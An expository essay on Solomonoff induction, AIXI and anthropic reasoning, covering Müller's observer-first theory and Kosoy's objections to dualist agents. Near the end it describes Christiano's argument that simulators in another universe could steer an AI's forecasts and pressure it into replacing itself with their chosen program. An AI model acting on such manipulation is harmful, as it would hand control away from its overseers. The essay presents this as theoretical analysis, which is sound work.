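The usual test case is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to do an experiment to decide between two equally simple theories, the second of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. The philosopher tells them not to bother and argues that we are a trillion times more likely to find ourselves in the world with more observers.

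A Solomonoff inductor splits the second theory into a separate hypothesis for each place where its percepts might come from, such as "the second theory, and I am person 538,984,236,587". If the people are numbered in a list, specifying one of the trillion numbers takes about 40 bits. These extra bits cancel out the extra hypotheses, as they did for the universe with two matching observers. On this calculation, the size of the population makes no difference and the philosopher is wrong.

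Some people object that low numbers are shorter than high ones. If person $k$ costs $\log_2 k$ bits, that hypothesis gets a weight of $1/k$, and the total for a trillion people is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10^{12}}\approx 28.$$

The crowded theory would then be 28 times as probable, which satisfies neither the philosopher nor their opponents. This calculation overlooks that the machine must also be able to determine where the number ends. A simple code makes this possible by putting 0s in front of the number, one fewer than the number has binary digits.

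| Person | Code | Weight of each | Weight of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 010, 011 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 00100 to 00111 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The rows add up to less than one however many people there are. With this code, even an infinite population has at most twice the weight of person 1 alone. Other codes give other limits, but every code has one, because the weights of programs that mark their own ends can't add up to more than one.

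Coordinates of a fixed length favoured the universe with two observers, but a larger universe needs longer coordinates. If it has eight times the volume and the same density of people, each position takes three more bits to specify. This divides each person's weight by eight, but there are eight times as many people, so the total weight again stays the same. The total rises only if people are packed more densely, because then more of the possible positions are occupied. So the philosopher would need a theory with a higher density of observers, not just more of them, and observations of our own neighbourhood already limit how high the density can be here.

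None of this undermines the physics-plus-location argument. Even a full 40-bit penalty on the crowded world would equal only 40 microseconds of camera data. The dispute affects which of two physical worlds the leading programs simulate, and only when the two worlds' laws are almost equally simple and fit the data equally well.

### Whether a program can be about electrons

A LessWrong commenter called TAG objects that even if the leading program runs the equations of physics, it is still a list of instructions, and no instruction asserts that anything exists. Solomonoff inductors contain "computer programmes, not explanations, not hypotheses and not beliefs", according to a comment in the discussion of *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*.

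The objection relies on a distinction in the philosophy of science between realists, who take a successful theory to describe what exists, and instrumentalists, who ask only that it predict observations correctly. TAG accepts that Solomonoff induction serves instrumentalists well but denies that it can give realists a description of what exists.

One of TAG's examples is the equation $f = ma$ (force equals mass times acceleration), which has the same form as $P = IV$ (power equals current times voltage). An equation alone doesn't determine what its letters stand for, so physics students learn that from their teachers. In machine code, both equations become an instruction to multiply two stored numbers. A programmer may call one of the numbers MASS to help human readers, but the program runs identically without the name.

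Physics textbooks also need interpreting, so that need alone can't show that simulations are worse than ordinary science. TAG replies that simulations need an extra step. A physicist starts from equations and asks what they mean, whereas somebody looking at a program must first recover the equations from millions of small operations. That is a serious practical difficulty, but the program still has some meaning, because part of it turns the simulated state into the camera's bits. If a stored number always determines how bright a pixel will be, it is at least a candidate for representing light. The program's symbols therefore have some connection to observation, as physicists' symbols do.

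A harder problem, which the counter illustrated, is that programs with different inner workings can print the same file. Quantum theory allows several outcomes for a measurement. On the many-worlds account they all happen, each in its own branch of the universe, while on a collapse account only one does. One program could compute all the branches, use random input bits to choose one and print what the camera in that branch receives, leaving the other branches on the work tape. A second program could make the same choices with the same random bits but then erase the branches it didn't choose.

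The two programs print identical files if the erased branches would never have affected the chosen one again. The program that erases branches needs more code. The other needs more tape, but only the length of the code affects a program's prior weight. If the extra code takes 50 bits, the odds are about a quadrillion to one in favour of the program that keeps all the branches, and no observation can change them. It is unclear whether this is a reason to believe in the other branches. The same comment accepts that short programs are more likely to turn up in random bits, "but what has that to do with constructing a true model of the universe?"

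Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue that complicated hypotheses must on the whole be less probable, because infinitely many complications are possible and they must share a finite amount of probability. One character objects that this would hold for any way of counting complications, even counting a machine's wheels and gears. The other character replies mainly about who invented the argument, and TAG complains in the comments that the objection deserves a proper answer. The lack of an answer does limited harm to forecasts, since data eventually correct a poor choice of prior, but it leaves the quadrillion-to-one odds unsupported, because those odds come only from the way of counting.

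### A rule for finding electrons

To say that a program contains electrons, we need a decoding rule $\phi$ that takes a state $m$ of the machine's memory and returns an arrangement of electrons. Let $F$ be the part of the program that moves the simulation forward by one moment, and let $G$ be the physical law that does the same for electrons. A natural requirement is

$$\phi(F(m)) = G(\phi(m)).$$

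Running the program and then decoding with $\phi$ must give the same result as decoding with $\phi$ and then applying the law. A real simulation of electrons passes this test if $\phi$ reads the positions from the right cells of the work tape.

A program that only counts 1, 2, 3, ... can also pass this test. Let $\phi$ be a huge table that lists, for each number, where all the electrons are at that moment. The next number then decodes to exactly the arrangement the law requires. But the electrons come from the table, not the program. Hutter's treatment of the string of all numbers suggests fixing this by counting the bits in the decoder. If a 2,000-bit decoder finds electrons in one program's memory, while the decoder for another program has to include all 160,000 bits of physics, it is reasonable to say that only the first program contains electrons.

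This rule seems to capture what the critics mean, but it leaves much to judgement, because lengths depend on the machine and some cases will be borderline. For example, a program can calculate what a camera sees by following light from a lamp until some of it reaches the lens. It can also trace lines backwards from the lens to the lamp, never calculating the light that misses the camera. A short decoder will find the lamp in both programs. In the backward program, though, a decoder could find the light that misses the camera only by doing the optics itself, so whether the program contains that light depends on how much work we allow the decoder to do.

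We could avoid decoding by writing the hypotheses in a programming language that declares what kinds of things there are. But the language will favour worlds made of the kinds of things it is built around, such as objects or processes. Choosing a language would therefore settle in advance part of what the realist wanted to find out.

To write the decoder, we must also know what we are looking for. A rule written for atoms as solid balls may find nothing in a program that computes quantum fields, even if that program perfectly predicts every experiment with atoms. *Ontology identification*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, raises this problem for an imaginary agent built to make as much diamond as possible. The agent has unlimited computing power, but its designers would still struggle to write a rule that measures the amount of diamond. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so the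 rule would have to recognise diamond even in physics that nobody has thought of.

### The reply and the four readings

The critics accept the evidence reading, since their argument depends on it. The physics program beats the similar-pictures program only because it predicts the file better.

Their argument is strongest against a careless version of the hypotheses reading, which assumes that a hypothesis about percepts must be shallow. If hypotheses are programs, the leading ones for a rich stream very probably simulate physical things, and they are distinct from programs that print the same bits by other means. If hypotheses are only probabilities of strings, the reading survives, because the many-worlds program and the erasing program still belong to a single entry. But that entry has to give the right probabilities for every possible continuation of the file, including what the robot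 would see if somebody moved the sofa, and getting those right takes a great deal of physics.

*Solomonoff's solipsism* does not support the existence reading, but the critics don't establish the opposite view either. With a decoder, we can add up the weights of all programs that contain electrons and call the total a credence in electrons. But we supply the decoder ourselves, and part of the total depends on odds that no observation can change. Müller starts without assuming a world, which shows that a different attitude is possible.

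The argument does not change AIXI's goal. Even if AIXI's best program simulated every atom in the room, the decision formula would use only the rewards that the program prints. To give AIXI a goal that involves lamps, somebody would have to replace the reward with a rule that finds lamps on the work tape. That rule is the kind of decoder that the diamond maker's designers would struggle to write.

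## Müller's theory, in which the world is derived from the observer

Only somebody who already believes in a world needs a decoder to check whether a program describes it. The physicist Markus Müller starts with the observer instead. He accepts that Solomonoff's formula predicts what an observer will see next, makes it the basic law of nature, and tries to derive the world from it.

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller motivates this with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a simulation, and asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, laughs at the question. In the doctor's view, the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Nobody else could test the answer, because the simulated person will report having woken up whether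 or not the patient did. Müller thinks the question still has an answer, at least a probability, and that a description of the world can't supply it.

### A law about the next state

In *Law without law*, which he first circulated in 2017 and published in 2020, Müller postulates that an observer is always in some observer state, a finite string $x$. The next state is $x$ with one more bit $a$ added, and the chance of each bit is

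$$P_U(a\mid x)=\frac{M_U(xa)}{M_U(x0)+M_U(x1)}.$$

$M_U$ is the universal prior for the machine $U$. The denominator normalizes it, as Solomonoff did, so that the probabilities of the next bit sum to one and every state has a successor. The postulate doesn't mention a world, physical laws or a clock. It gives the actual chance of the next bit, not an agent's degree of confidence in it. A result counts as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine.

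An observer state contains all the information in the observer at one moment, both current perceptions and memories, including those the observer isn't conscious of. Müller roughly compares it to a raw dump of a brain's contents. Every finite string is the state of some conceivable observer, although almost none of these observers resembles a person or an animal.

An observer state differs from a percept stream mainly in that it is the observer, rather than a string that belongs to one. The robot's file is a percept stream because it belongs to a robot with a camera in a room. If two robots in distant galaxies have identical files, there are two robots with matching percept streams, but both contain the same single observer state.

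Müller would also like observer states to be able to shrink, since people forget things, but algorithmic probability applies to strings that only grow. He therefore proves his theorems in a version that assumes observers never forget, and he calls its postulates "deficient". In that version, an observer state has the same form as a percept string, with every earlier state at its beginning.

### How a world appears

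Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, gives the example of a bat flying through a cave. The bat may next see more of the cave or a huge rock of gold appearing from nowhere. Both can come next because there are no laws of physics yet to exclude the gold. If bats nearly always see more cave, the probabilities alone must explain it.

The toy machine with three rules isn't universal, but it shows how they could. Suppose its rescaled probabilities, which are 7/8, 9/10 and 17/18 for the first three bits of 0101…, are an observer's actual chances. If the bits are still alternating after twenty steps, the chance of a break at the next step is about one in four million. Multiplying the probabilities for all the bits of 0101… gives the observer a 7/10 chance of seeing that sequence for ever. There is a 3/10 chance that the pattern breaks at some point, after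 which every bit is a fair coin toss.

A Solomonoff inductor with these numbers would be learning which source produces its bits, but in Müller's theory there is no source. The first few bits come out by chance, and once they have alternated for a while, the objective chance of further alternation is high.

His general theorem holds for any computable measure $\mu$:

$$P\Bigl\{P(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\to 0 \text{ for both bits } b\Bigr\}\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}.$$

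With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the observer's chances approach those that $\mu$ would give. The proof uses Solomonoff's convergence theorem, although the observer's stream is drawn from the rescaled universal prior and not from $\mu$. By the theorem, the universal prior's forecasts converge to $\mu$ on a set of streams that has $\mu$-probability one. By dominance, this set has probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ under the universal prior. Rescaling never lowers a probability, so the observer's stream falls in the set with at least that probability.

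The guarantee holds only in the limit of an endless life without forgetting, and it gives no time by which order must appear. Müller doesn't know whether convergence to some computable $\mu$ is certain, but he assumes it from that point on. The bound is also tiny for any realistic physics. With Hutter's estimate of 160,000 bits, it is about $2^{-160{,}000}$, while the bound for a stream of only zeros is far larger. So the theorem gives a reason to expect simple laws over complicated ones, but it doesn't explain why anyone sees a world as rich as ours. Müller regards the particular laws as a matter of chance.

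Müller gets from $\mu$ to a world by considering the short program that generates $\mu$. On a monotone machine with random input, this program prints the observer's state bit by bit. Müller proposes that this process is what the observer calls the external world. A "locator function" reads the observer's state off the process, much as Hutter's observer program does, but Hutter assumes that the world exists. A computation with a short program starts in a simple state and usually grows more complicated. An observer who works out the laws and calculates backwards will therefore find simpler and simpler states until they reach a beginning, which Müller compares to the big bang.

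"Emergence" here means that the observer's chances become nearly what they would be if the observer were part of that computation. No machine has to run the computation. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller calls such computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". The observer still has good reason to avoid a falling brick, because the computation in which the brick lands on the observer's foot also gives the right chance of pain.

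The emergent world is only as definite as $\mu$ makes it. For the robot bolted to the floor, a program with one lamp and a program with a second lamp behind the robot generate the same $\mu$. Müller compares the choice between such programs to a choice of coordinates. On his view, then, there seems to be no further fact about the second lamp for the robot to discover.

### Whether two observers share a world

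Suppose Alice has settled into such a world and meets Bob there. Her world's laws give probabilities, which Müller writes as $P_{3rd}$, for what will happen to the information in Bob's brain. But Bob's brain also contains an observer state, and the postulate alone gives the probabilities, $P_{1st}$, for what that state will become next. So even if Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, it doesn't follow immediately that Bob is almost certain to see it.

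In *Law without law*, Müller proves that $P_{1st}$ and $P_{3rd}$ agree in the long run if a computable rule picks Bob's state out of Alice's world and that state keeps growing for ever without losing anything. $P_{3rd}$ is then a computable measure, so by Solomonoff's theorem the difference between the two tends to zero with probability one under $P_{3rd}$. Müller calls this the emergence of objective reality.

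The agreement can fail while Bob's state is still simple. Let $K(z)$ be the length of the shortest program for Bob's state $z$, and $K(P_{3rd})$ the same for $P_{3rd}$, which includes the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it. If $K(z)$ is much smaller than $K(P_{3rd})$, then $z$ doesn't contain enough information to pick out that world. Müller conjectures that Bob's own chances will then differ from those Alice sees, and calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie". A robot with ten bits in its file would be a probabilistic zombie. The robot with the million-bit camera wouldn't meet the condition for long, since one second of noise takes more bits than Hutter's physics program.

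Müller's "zombies" have experiences, despite the name, and in *Algorithmic idealism* he calls them "changelings" instead. His example is Charlie, who lives in a simulated world on your desk and has a state complex enough to identify that world. You put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, and the Charlie on your screen is astonished. But Charlie's state just before the rabbit appeared was the same as it would have been without your interference, so the probabilities of what Charlie would experience next were the same too. Charlie therefore most probably goes on living in a world without the rabbit. The astonished person on the screen is a changeling, who has experiences and remembers being Charlie but is a very unlikely successor.

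Death produces a similar split. In an example from *Law without law*, a meteorite has a 99% probability of killing Bob in Alice's world. Bob's state must have a successor, so his death can't be what happens next from his point of view. Müller suspects that Bob's unbroken survival, with all his memories, is an artefact of assuming that observers never forget. He speculates that in a better theory the impact would erase most of Bob's memory and his path through the states would start over.

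### Boltzmann brains without counting

Müller mainly applies his theory to Boltzmann brains, the chance fluctuations with false memories that Srednicki and Hartle discussed. Suppose a huge universe contains one Bob on a planet, in state $x$, and $10^{90}$ fluctuations that contain exactly the same state. Bob is about to have an ordinary minute, while the fluctuations are about to experience chaos. If we start from the physical world and give each copy an equal chance of being us, the odds are $10^{90}$ to 1 that we are about to experience chaos.

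Müller rejects the question of which copy you are, since you are the state $x$ and all the copies contain it. He asks instead which bits will follow $x$. That depends on the weights of the programs that print $x$, and he compares several ways a program could find $x$ in the universe. For example, $x$ could be a minute of film from the million-bit camera, and the instructions for finding a matching fluctuation could take 1,000 bits.

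| Where the program finds $x$ | Program length | Log loss on $x$ | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the robot on the planet | 170,000 | 12,000,000 | 12,170,000 |
| In fluctuations picked without regard to their content | about 170,000 | about 60,000,000 | about 60,170,000 |
| In a fluctuation picked because it matches $x$ | about 12,171,000 | 0 | about 12,171,000 |

The second program is short, but a fluctuation picked at random will almost never contain this particular film. The third is certain to print $x$, but only because it contains a full description of $x$. Müller concludes that the fluctuations are zombies and that the next minute will be ordinary.

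The third program comes closer than his argument suggests. Describing $x$ takes about 12,170,000 bits, and the program on the planet needs the same number once its log loss is included. The matching program is therefore longer only by the length of its search instructions. A difference of 1,000 bits still makes the odds $2^{1000}$ to 1 in favour of the ordinary minute. As with the presumptuous philosopher, the number of copies doesn't matter, because it is cancelled by the about 299 bits needed to single one out.

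A Solomonoff inductor in state $x$ would make the same forecast, but the forecast would fail for $10^{90}$ of the beings who made it. Someone who starts from the physical world will think these failures matter. Müller has to reply that we can't infer the chances for anyone in state $x$ from them, because $x$ hardly ever leads to the states that follow in the fluctuations. His reply therefore works only if the formula is a law of nature. If it were advice to creatures in a world that already exists, it would be bad advice for nearly all of them. He also infers that cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains, a test that some of them hoped to use.

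He applies the same reasoning to simulations that receive no outside input after they start. In his view, running one only displays a computation that already exists mathematically, so even a simulation of torture is ethically unproblematic, like showing a documentary about a war. If outsiders intervene in the simulation or talk to its inhabitants, they change what the inhabitants are likely to experience and can do real harm. Acting on this view would be dangerous, because if the postulate is false, the person running a closed simulation of torture may be causing the suffering.

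### Two postulates and later work

*Algorithmic idealism* separates the general idea from the bit strings. Müller's first postulate is that there is a set of "self states", his new name for observer states, and that everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment depends on its self state. The second is that one self state follows another with an objective likelihood, the one a universal method of induction would give. The theory of growing strings becomes the "bit model", one of several ways to make the postulates precise. Müller also changes his account of probability, so that the likelihoods now express what an agent that knew its complete state should believe will happen to it.

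The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, and Müller has since posted an expanded version online. He describes the "erasure problem" as the main unfinished task. A better model would let self states lose information and still allow a proof that a simple external world emerges. He is working on such a model but doesn't have one yet.

In slides for a 2026 talk, Müller also presents a result, obtained with Caroline Jones, against assigning probabilities by counting copies. Suppose somebody copies Freya and Wigner into 100 laboratories while they sleep, one pair in each. A fair coin is tossed in every laboratory, and if it lands heads, the Freya there is copied once more. About 100 Freyas are then in laboratories where the coin landed heads, and about 50 are in laboratories where it landed tails. If all copies deserve equal weight, a Freya who wakes should give tails a probability of 1/3, while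 the Wigner beside her, who knows the same facts about the same coin, should give it 1/2.

Jones and Müller prove that equal weighting can't be combined with two other principles, probabilistic consistency and a rule against changing probabilities in response to irrelevant information. This weakens the case for treating $10^{90}$ to 1 as the obvious answer about Boltzmann brains, but it doesn't establish Müller's alternative, since one could keep equal weighting and give up one of the other principles.

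### Objections and replies

Many of the theory's distinctive predictions are private. For example, if Charlie goes on living without the rabbit, nobody at the desk will ever know. Müller replies that one theory makes both the private and the public predictions, so success with the public ones is evidence for the private ones. But his law agrees with physics in ordinary experiments by design, so those experiments can't favour it over physics combined with a rule for counting copies, which makes the opposite private predictions.

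Quantum theory might provide a better test. Müller hopes to derive some of its peculiar features from his own theory, and says that his theory could be falsified if it predicted only classical behaviour. So far he has a preliminary result about Bell inequalities, which limit how closely distant measurements can agree if ordinary shared causes explain the agreement. One standard measure of agreement can't exceed 2 in that case, while quantum theory allows up to about 2.83. In *Law without law*, Müller describes an observer who sometimes forgets a failed run and returns to an earlier state, and the measure reaches 4, which exceeds the quantum limit as well as the classical one.

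The doctor objects that the patient isn't uncertain about any fact. Müller answers that anybody can undergo such an experiment and there will be an outcome, so it is implausible that nothing can be said about it beforehand. The doctor can agree that every copy will experience something, and can even predict what each one will experience. They disagree about whether one of those experiences is the patient's own future, and Müller's reply assumes that it is.

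The choice of universal machine causes more trouble. Müller concedes that, for any given state, we can find a machine that gives the next bit almost any probability we like. He requires us to choose one machine and keep it, and he defends relying only on what holds for all machines by comparing this with the move from certainty to probability. A 50% chance that a photon will pass through a mirror doesn't determine how many of ten photons will pass through, but it is still useful for betting. A set of probability assignments that agree in the long run is weaker still, but he thinks it can also guide bets.

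This works for regularities that an observer has seen many times. It helps the patient much less, because he wants to know about one particular transition, and different machines can assign it different probabilities. The Boltzmann brain result has the same weakness. A machine with a built-in routine for finding fluctuations could eliminate the 1,000-bit margin, so the odds are persuasive only to someone who already considers such machines unnatural. By Müller's own standard, then, the ordinary minute isn't strictly a prediction for any single state $x$.

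Critics may also suspect that Müller's use of computability assumes some physics from the start. He does make a physical assumption when he argues that his law agrees with known science. He assumes that some algorithm can calculate the probabilities of the outcomes of any experiment we can describe. He denies that this makes space or time discrete, since a finite program can specify continuous equations. The emergence theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only the mathematical notion of a computable function, which Müller regards as part of logical reasoning and not as a discovery about matter.

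That answers the charge that he assumes particular laws, but most of the explanation still comes from the postulate. It gives every computable pattern a positive weight and gives simpler patterns more, so it is unsurprising that observers tend to find simple computable patterns. Müller chose this formula partly because induction succeeds in the world we know, and he then uses the formula to explain why that world is orderly. It is legitimate to choose a law for what it would explain, but someone who asks why nature is orderly at all can fairly ask why an observer's chances should follow a formula that favours order.

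## A towel over the camera and rules triggered by observations

Müller's law and Solomonoff's predictor both favour streams that follow short rules. But a rule that is short when stated in terms of a camera's pixels can be very long when stated in terms of matter. Vanessa Kosoy, who wants an agent's hypotheses to describe the universe from outside, argues that this mismatch makes agents like AIXI give significant weight to absurd hypotheses.

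Kosoy told Filan that such an agent's hypothesis has to combine the laws of physics with a bridge rule that translates them into percepts. Quantum field theory describes fields, but it doesn't specify what a person's eyes will receive when they turn their head two degrees to the right. Kosoy calls the translation "something monstrous" and finds this suspicious in itself. Short programs were preferred because true theories are supposed to be simple, and simple laws are no longer simple once a monstrous bridge rule is attached.

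Then somebody throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent can consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds only while some pixel is lit, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a different value when all the pixels are black. Scientists would dismiss this hypothesis at once, but Kosoy thinks a dualist agent would find it quite reasonable.

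### Cheap for a camera, expensive for physics

The rival needs little extra code because it reuses the main hypothesis's bridge rule, which already finds the camera and works out its pixels. The rival adds only a test for whether all the pixels are 0 and an instruction to change one stored number. Written as a law of physics, the same exception would be very long. Physics doesn't single out towels or cameras, so the law would have to describe this particular camera from scratch. In the example of the furnished room, finding the robot and reading its camera took 10,000 bits.

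If the rival needs $k$ more bits than the main hypothesis, it has $2^{-k}$ times the weight. That is 1/1,024 for 10 bits and about one in a billion for 30. Both hypotheses make the same forecasts until the pixels first go black, so observations before then don't change the ratio.

One such rival hardly matters, but there are many, because the trigger could be an all-white picture, an all-red picture, or two identical pictures in a row, and the consequence could be almost anything.

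| Extra bits in each rival | Number of rivals | Combined weight, if the main hypothesis has 1 | Probability that one of them is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.09% |

Suppose four of the hundred 10-bit rivals are triggered by an all-black picture and differ only in what happens next. Somebody puts a towel over the camera and takes it off, and the room looks the same as before. This refutes all four, but the other 96 still have a combined probability of 8.6%. Longer rivals also survive, such as those triggered when the pixels have gone black twice or have been black for an hour.

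### How much harm the rivals do

The finite bound on total error, which Hutter also uses for AIXI, includes any error these rivals cause. Before the towel test, the robot gives the normal outcome a probability of 1,120/1,124, so it loses about 0.005 bits when that outcome occurs. If it tests all hundred rivals, the probabilities multiply to 1,024/1,124, a total loss of 0.13 bits. The bound for the camera example allows about 170,000 bits, the length of the physics program and its bridge rule. So a predictor can give the towel rule far more credence than a scientist would and still forecast almost perfectly.

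Triggers that depend on a clock behave similarly. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives strong bounds on total error but only weak ones on the error at any one step. For a computable stream, the predictor's probability of a surprise at step $n$ depends on $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$. Step 1,000,000 has a shorter description than most nearby steps, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to the pattern breaking there.

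The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle of the same form. Call a stone "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this puzzle. Elsewhere, Hutter writes that for every model we can construct another that fits the past equally well and diverges from some chosen year. Program length gives some reason to prefer "green", because "grue" needs extra bits for the date.

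A physicalist reasoner, which describes the universe from outside, could still consider such exceptions, for example a law that changes when the universe reaches some round number of years. But it wouldn't treat exceptions tied to its own camera as especially simple.

The towel rule can harm an agent more than it harms a predictor. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 every second, the maximum possible, and has a million seconds left. Somebody offers it a bonus of 100 to wear the towel for a minute. One 10-bit rival predicts that all reward will stop permanently once the pixels go black. The robot gives that rival a probability of 1 in 1,124, which lowers the expected total from wearing the towel by about 890, so the robot refuses. No rival can offset this loss by predicting higher ordinary rewards, because the robot already gets the maximum. If the rival needed 30 extra bits, the expected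 loss would be about a thousandth of a point, and the robot would accept.

A robot that refuses never gets the percepts that would refute the rival. Kosoy and Filan make the general point that nothing can falsify an agent's forecast about an action it never takes. Leike and Hutter's badly chosen machine trapped AIXI in the same way. In the towel example, a milder version of the trap can arise even if nobody chose the machine maliciously. Whether it does depends on whether $k$ is nearer to 10 or to 30, which again depends on the machine.

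### Why two programs don't help

Hutter's two-part theories, which separate the world program from the observer program, still allow rules triggered by observations. A world program that contains only physics can't easily refer to a camera, but the observer program reads the camera and can contain the trigger. It could print the pixels as usual until they are all 0, and only 0s after that. This pair of programs has ordinary physics throughout and needs only a few extra bits.

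Moving the code for reading the camera into the world program, and having the observer program copy the result, lets the world program test the pixels and change the physics itself by altering the constant. The pair's total length stays nearly the same. The prior over pairs differs from $M$ by at most a constant factor on any string, so it could hardly exclude rivals that $M$ includes.

Hutter's original rule selects only the shortest pair, so it discards a rival that is 10 bits longer. The rival remains if we keep every consistent theory, as Hutter also advises.

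Some triggers in the observer program deserve their weight. An all-black picture often means that a camera has failed, so it is sensible to consider the rule "once it goes black, it stays black". The two-part form at least lets us distinguish this claim about a camera from a claim about electromagnetism, but nothing in the form gives the second claim a much lower weight than the first.

### How long is a bridge rule?

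Hutter's 111 bits only pick out one person from lists of stars, planets and people. Kosoy is mainly thinking of the translation from quantum fields to the pixels of a camera, which could take many bits even if picking out a person takes few.

The robot is probably the easiest case, because its percepts already exist as bits in a memory chip. Specifying one point in the observable universe to within 10 nanometres and one nanosecond takes about 440 bits. The bridge rule must then follow the chip as the Earth turns and the robot moves. It must also specify the layout of the memory cells, the order in which to read them and the voltage that counts as a 1, and define voltage in terms of fields. All this might fit into a few thousand bits. A person's percepts are not already stored as bits, and a rule that turns the activity of nerve cells into a sequence of percepts could be far longer. Kosoy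 and her co-author Alexander Appel think a bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics, but neither they nor Hutter has written one out.

With a rich stream, better predictions soon make up for the length of even a very long bridge rule. In the furnished room, adding 10 million bits to the rule would delay the physics program's lead by only 200 seconds.

Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners can need far more data than this suggests. In their example, an agent guesses a password and gets a reward only if every digit is right. With 20 binary digits it needs about half a million attempts on average, and with 40 about half a trillion. Each extra digit doubles the average number of attempts because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. A camera reveals far more, so the example shows how slowly an agent with poor feedback can learn, not how long it takes to learn physics.

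The length of the bridge rule cancels out when we compare the main hypothesis with a towel rival, since both contain the same rule, but it matters when a competing hypothesis has a shorter one. Kosoy describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which intelligent beings live in another universe with simple laws and want to influence ours. They simulate an AI's surroundings and record its percepts somewhere easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. A hypothesis that reads the percepts there might be 100 bits shorter than one that reads a camera on Earth. The odds would then be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1 that the AI is in the simulation.

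Those beings could predict our world accurately until a decisive moment and then change the forecast. They might convince the AI, for example, that something terrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a program of their choice. It would discover the mistake only afterwards. The argument relies on strong assumptions about the other universe, since its inhabitants would have to exist, simulate this particular AI and leave the result where it takes few bits to find. Still, it shows how a difference in program length that is tiny compared with the length of the laws of physics could determine which world the AI believes it is in.

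### Events before the first percept

Kosoy also complains that a dualist agent can't reason about the time before it existed. She argues that it defines everything through its own experiences, so cosmology and the theory of evolution make no sense to it, although they tell us a great deal about the world and explain why we are here.

This is too strong as a claim about what the hypotheses can contain. A program can simulate billions of years on the work tape before it prints anything, and Hutter's world programs start at the big bang. Simulating the past can also improve forecasts. If the robot digs in a quarry, a program that has simulated ancient seas will predict shells in the rock, while a program whose simulation starts this morning has to encode each shell as it turns up.

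Kosoy and Appel make a narrower version of the complaint that is harder to answer. They write that a dualist agent takes its own existence as an axiom, so a theory gets no credit for explaining it. Suppose one theory makes it almost certain that life will arise and the robot's builders will evolve, while another gives this a probability of only $2^{-1000}$. One might expect the second theory to lose 1,000 bits, because most of its simulated histories contain no robot and so print nothing, and the missing output counts against it as soon as the first percept arrives.

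But a slightly longer program avoids nearly all of that loss. It runs the second theory with random input, starts again with new random bits if the history doesn't contain the robot, and prints percepts only from a history that does. The bridge rule already contains code for finding the robot, so the loop might take only 50 extra bits. The theory is then penalized 50 bits instead of 1,000 for failing to explain the robot's existence. The shells in the quarry can still count against it.

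### A simple source or a simple world

The mathematician Eigil Rischel contrasts two ways of using a simplicity prior. In AIXI's version, the external world is a machine that takes in our actions and produces our percepts, and we expect that machine to be simple. In the other, the whole world is a simple machine and we are one component of it. We then have to condition on the world being complicated enough to contain observers, which Rischel calls "Descartes' update". Rischel calls AIXI's version solipsism because it gives the agent's own existence a special role. This use of "solipsism" is milder than the certainty that only one mind exists, and is close to what "dualist" means here.

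Rischel thinks our observations are evidence against the solipsistic version. If our percepts came from a source that was likely to be simple, we should expect a largely empty universe. The laws of physics take at least tens or hundreds of bits to specify, which is a lot for such a source but may not be much more than the minimum for a world with somebody in it.

Suppose our laws take 400 bits to specify, and worlds with observers have a combined prior weight of $2^{-380}$. A prior over percept sources gives our laws a weight of about $2^{-400}$, before counting any bits for a bridge rule. The prior over worlds gives them $2^{-20}$ once we condition on observers. Finding our laws would therefore be astonishing under the prior over percept sources but fairly ordinary under the prior over worlds.

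This doesn't lead to very different forecasts, though. Conditioning on observers raises the weight of every inhabited world by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. A reasoner who starts with AIXI's prior and sees a crowded street has already ruled out the empty worlds. Rischel's ratio is better evidence against the assumption that an observer would have existed whatever the world was like, which concerns where the observer comes from rather than what will happen next.

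Rischel mentions two further coincidences. The laws of physics don't favour anybody's point of view, and the world Rischel observes contains a brain that seems to hold a copy of Rischel's own mind. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can explain the first, since laws without a privileged centre plus a location may well be the shortest program for a rich stream. The second is harder for AIXI to explain. Its hypotheses might include a chip in the robot that computes exactly the actions AIXI sends, but they take those actions as input, so they can't explain why the chip's output matches them.

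### Looking for one's own code

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as an attempt to do without the usual kind of bridge rules. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of various programs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief is a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and that the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set. An agent can't hold a complete model of a universe that includes itself, so the theory lets it leave some questions, including what its own code will do, without a definite probability.

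To find itself in a hypothetical universe, the agent looks for places where its program's output affects what happens. In Kosoy's example, an agent wonders whether it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program would output "lift the left hand" on seeing red, and then that it would output "lift the right hand". If the universe differs between these two cases, it is running the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see red. If the universe is the same in both cases, the agent has no reason to think it is in such a room.

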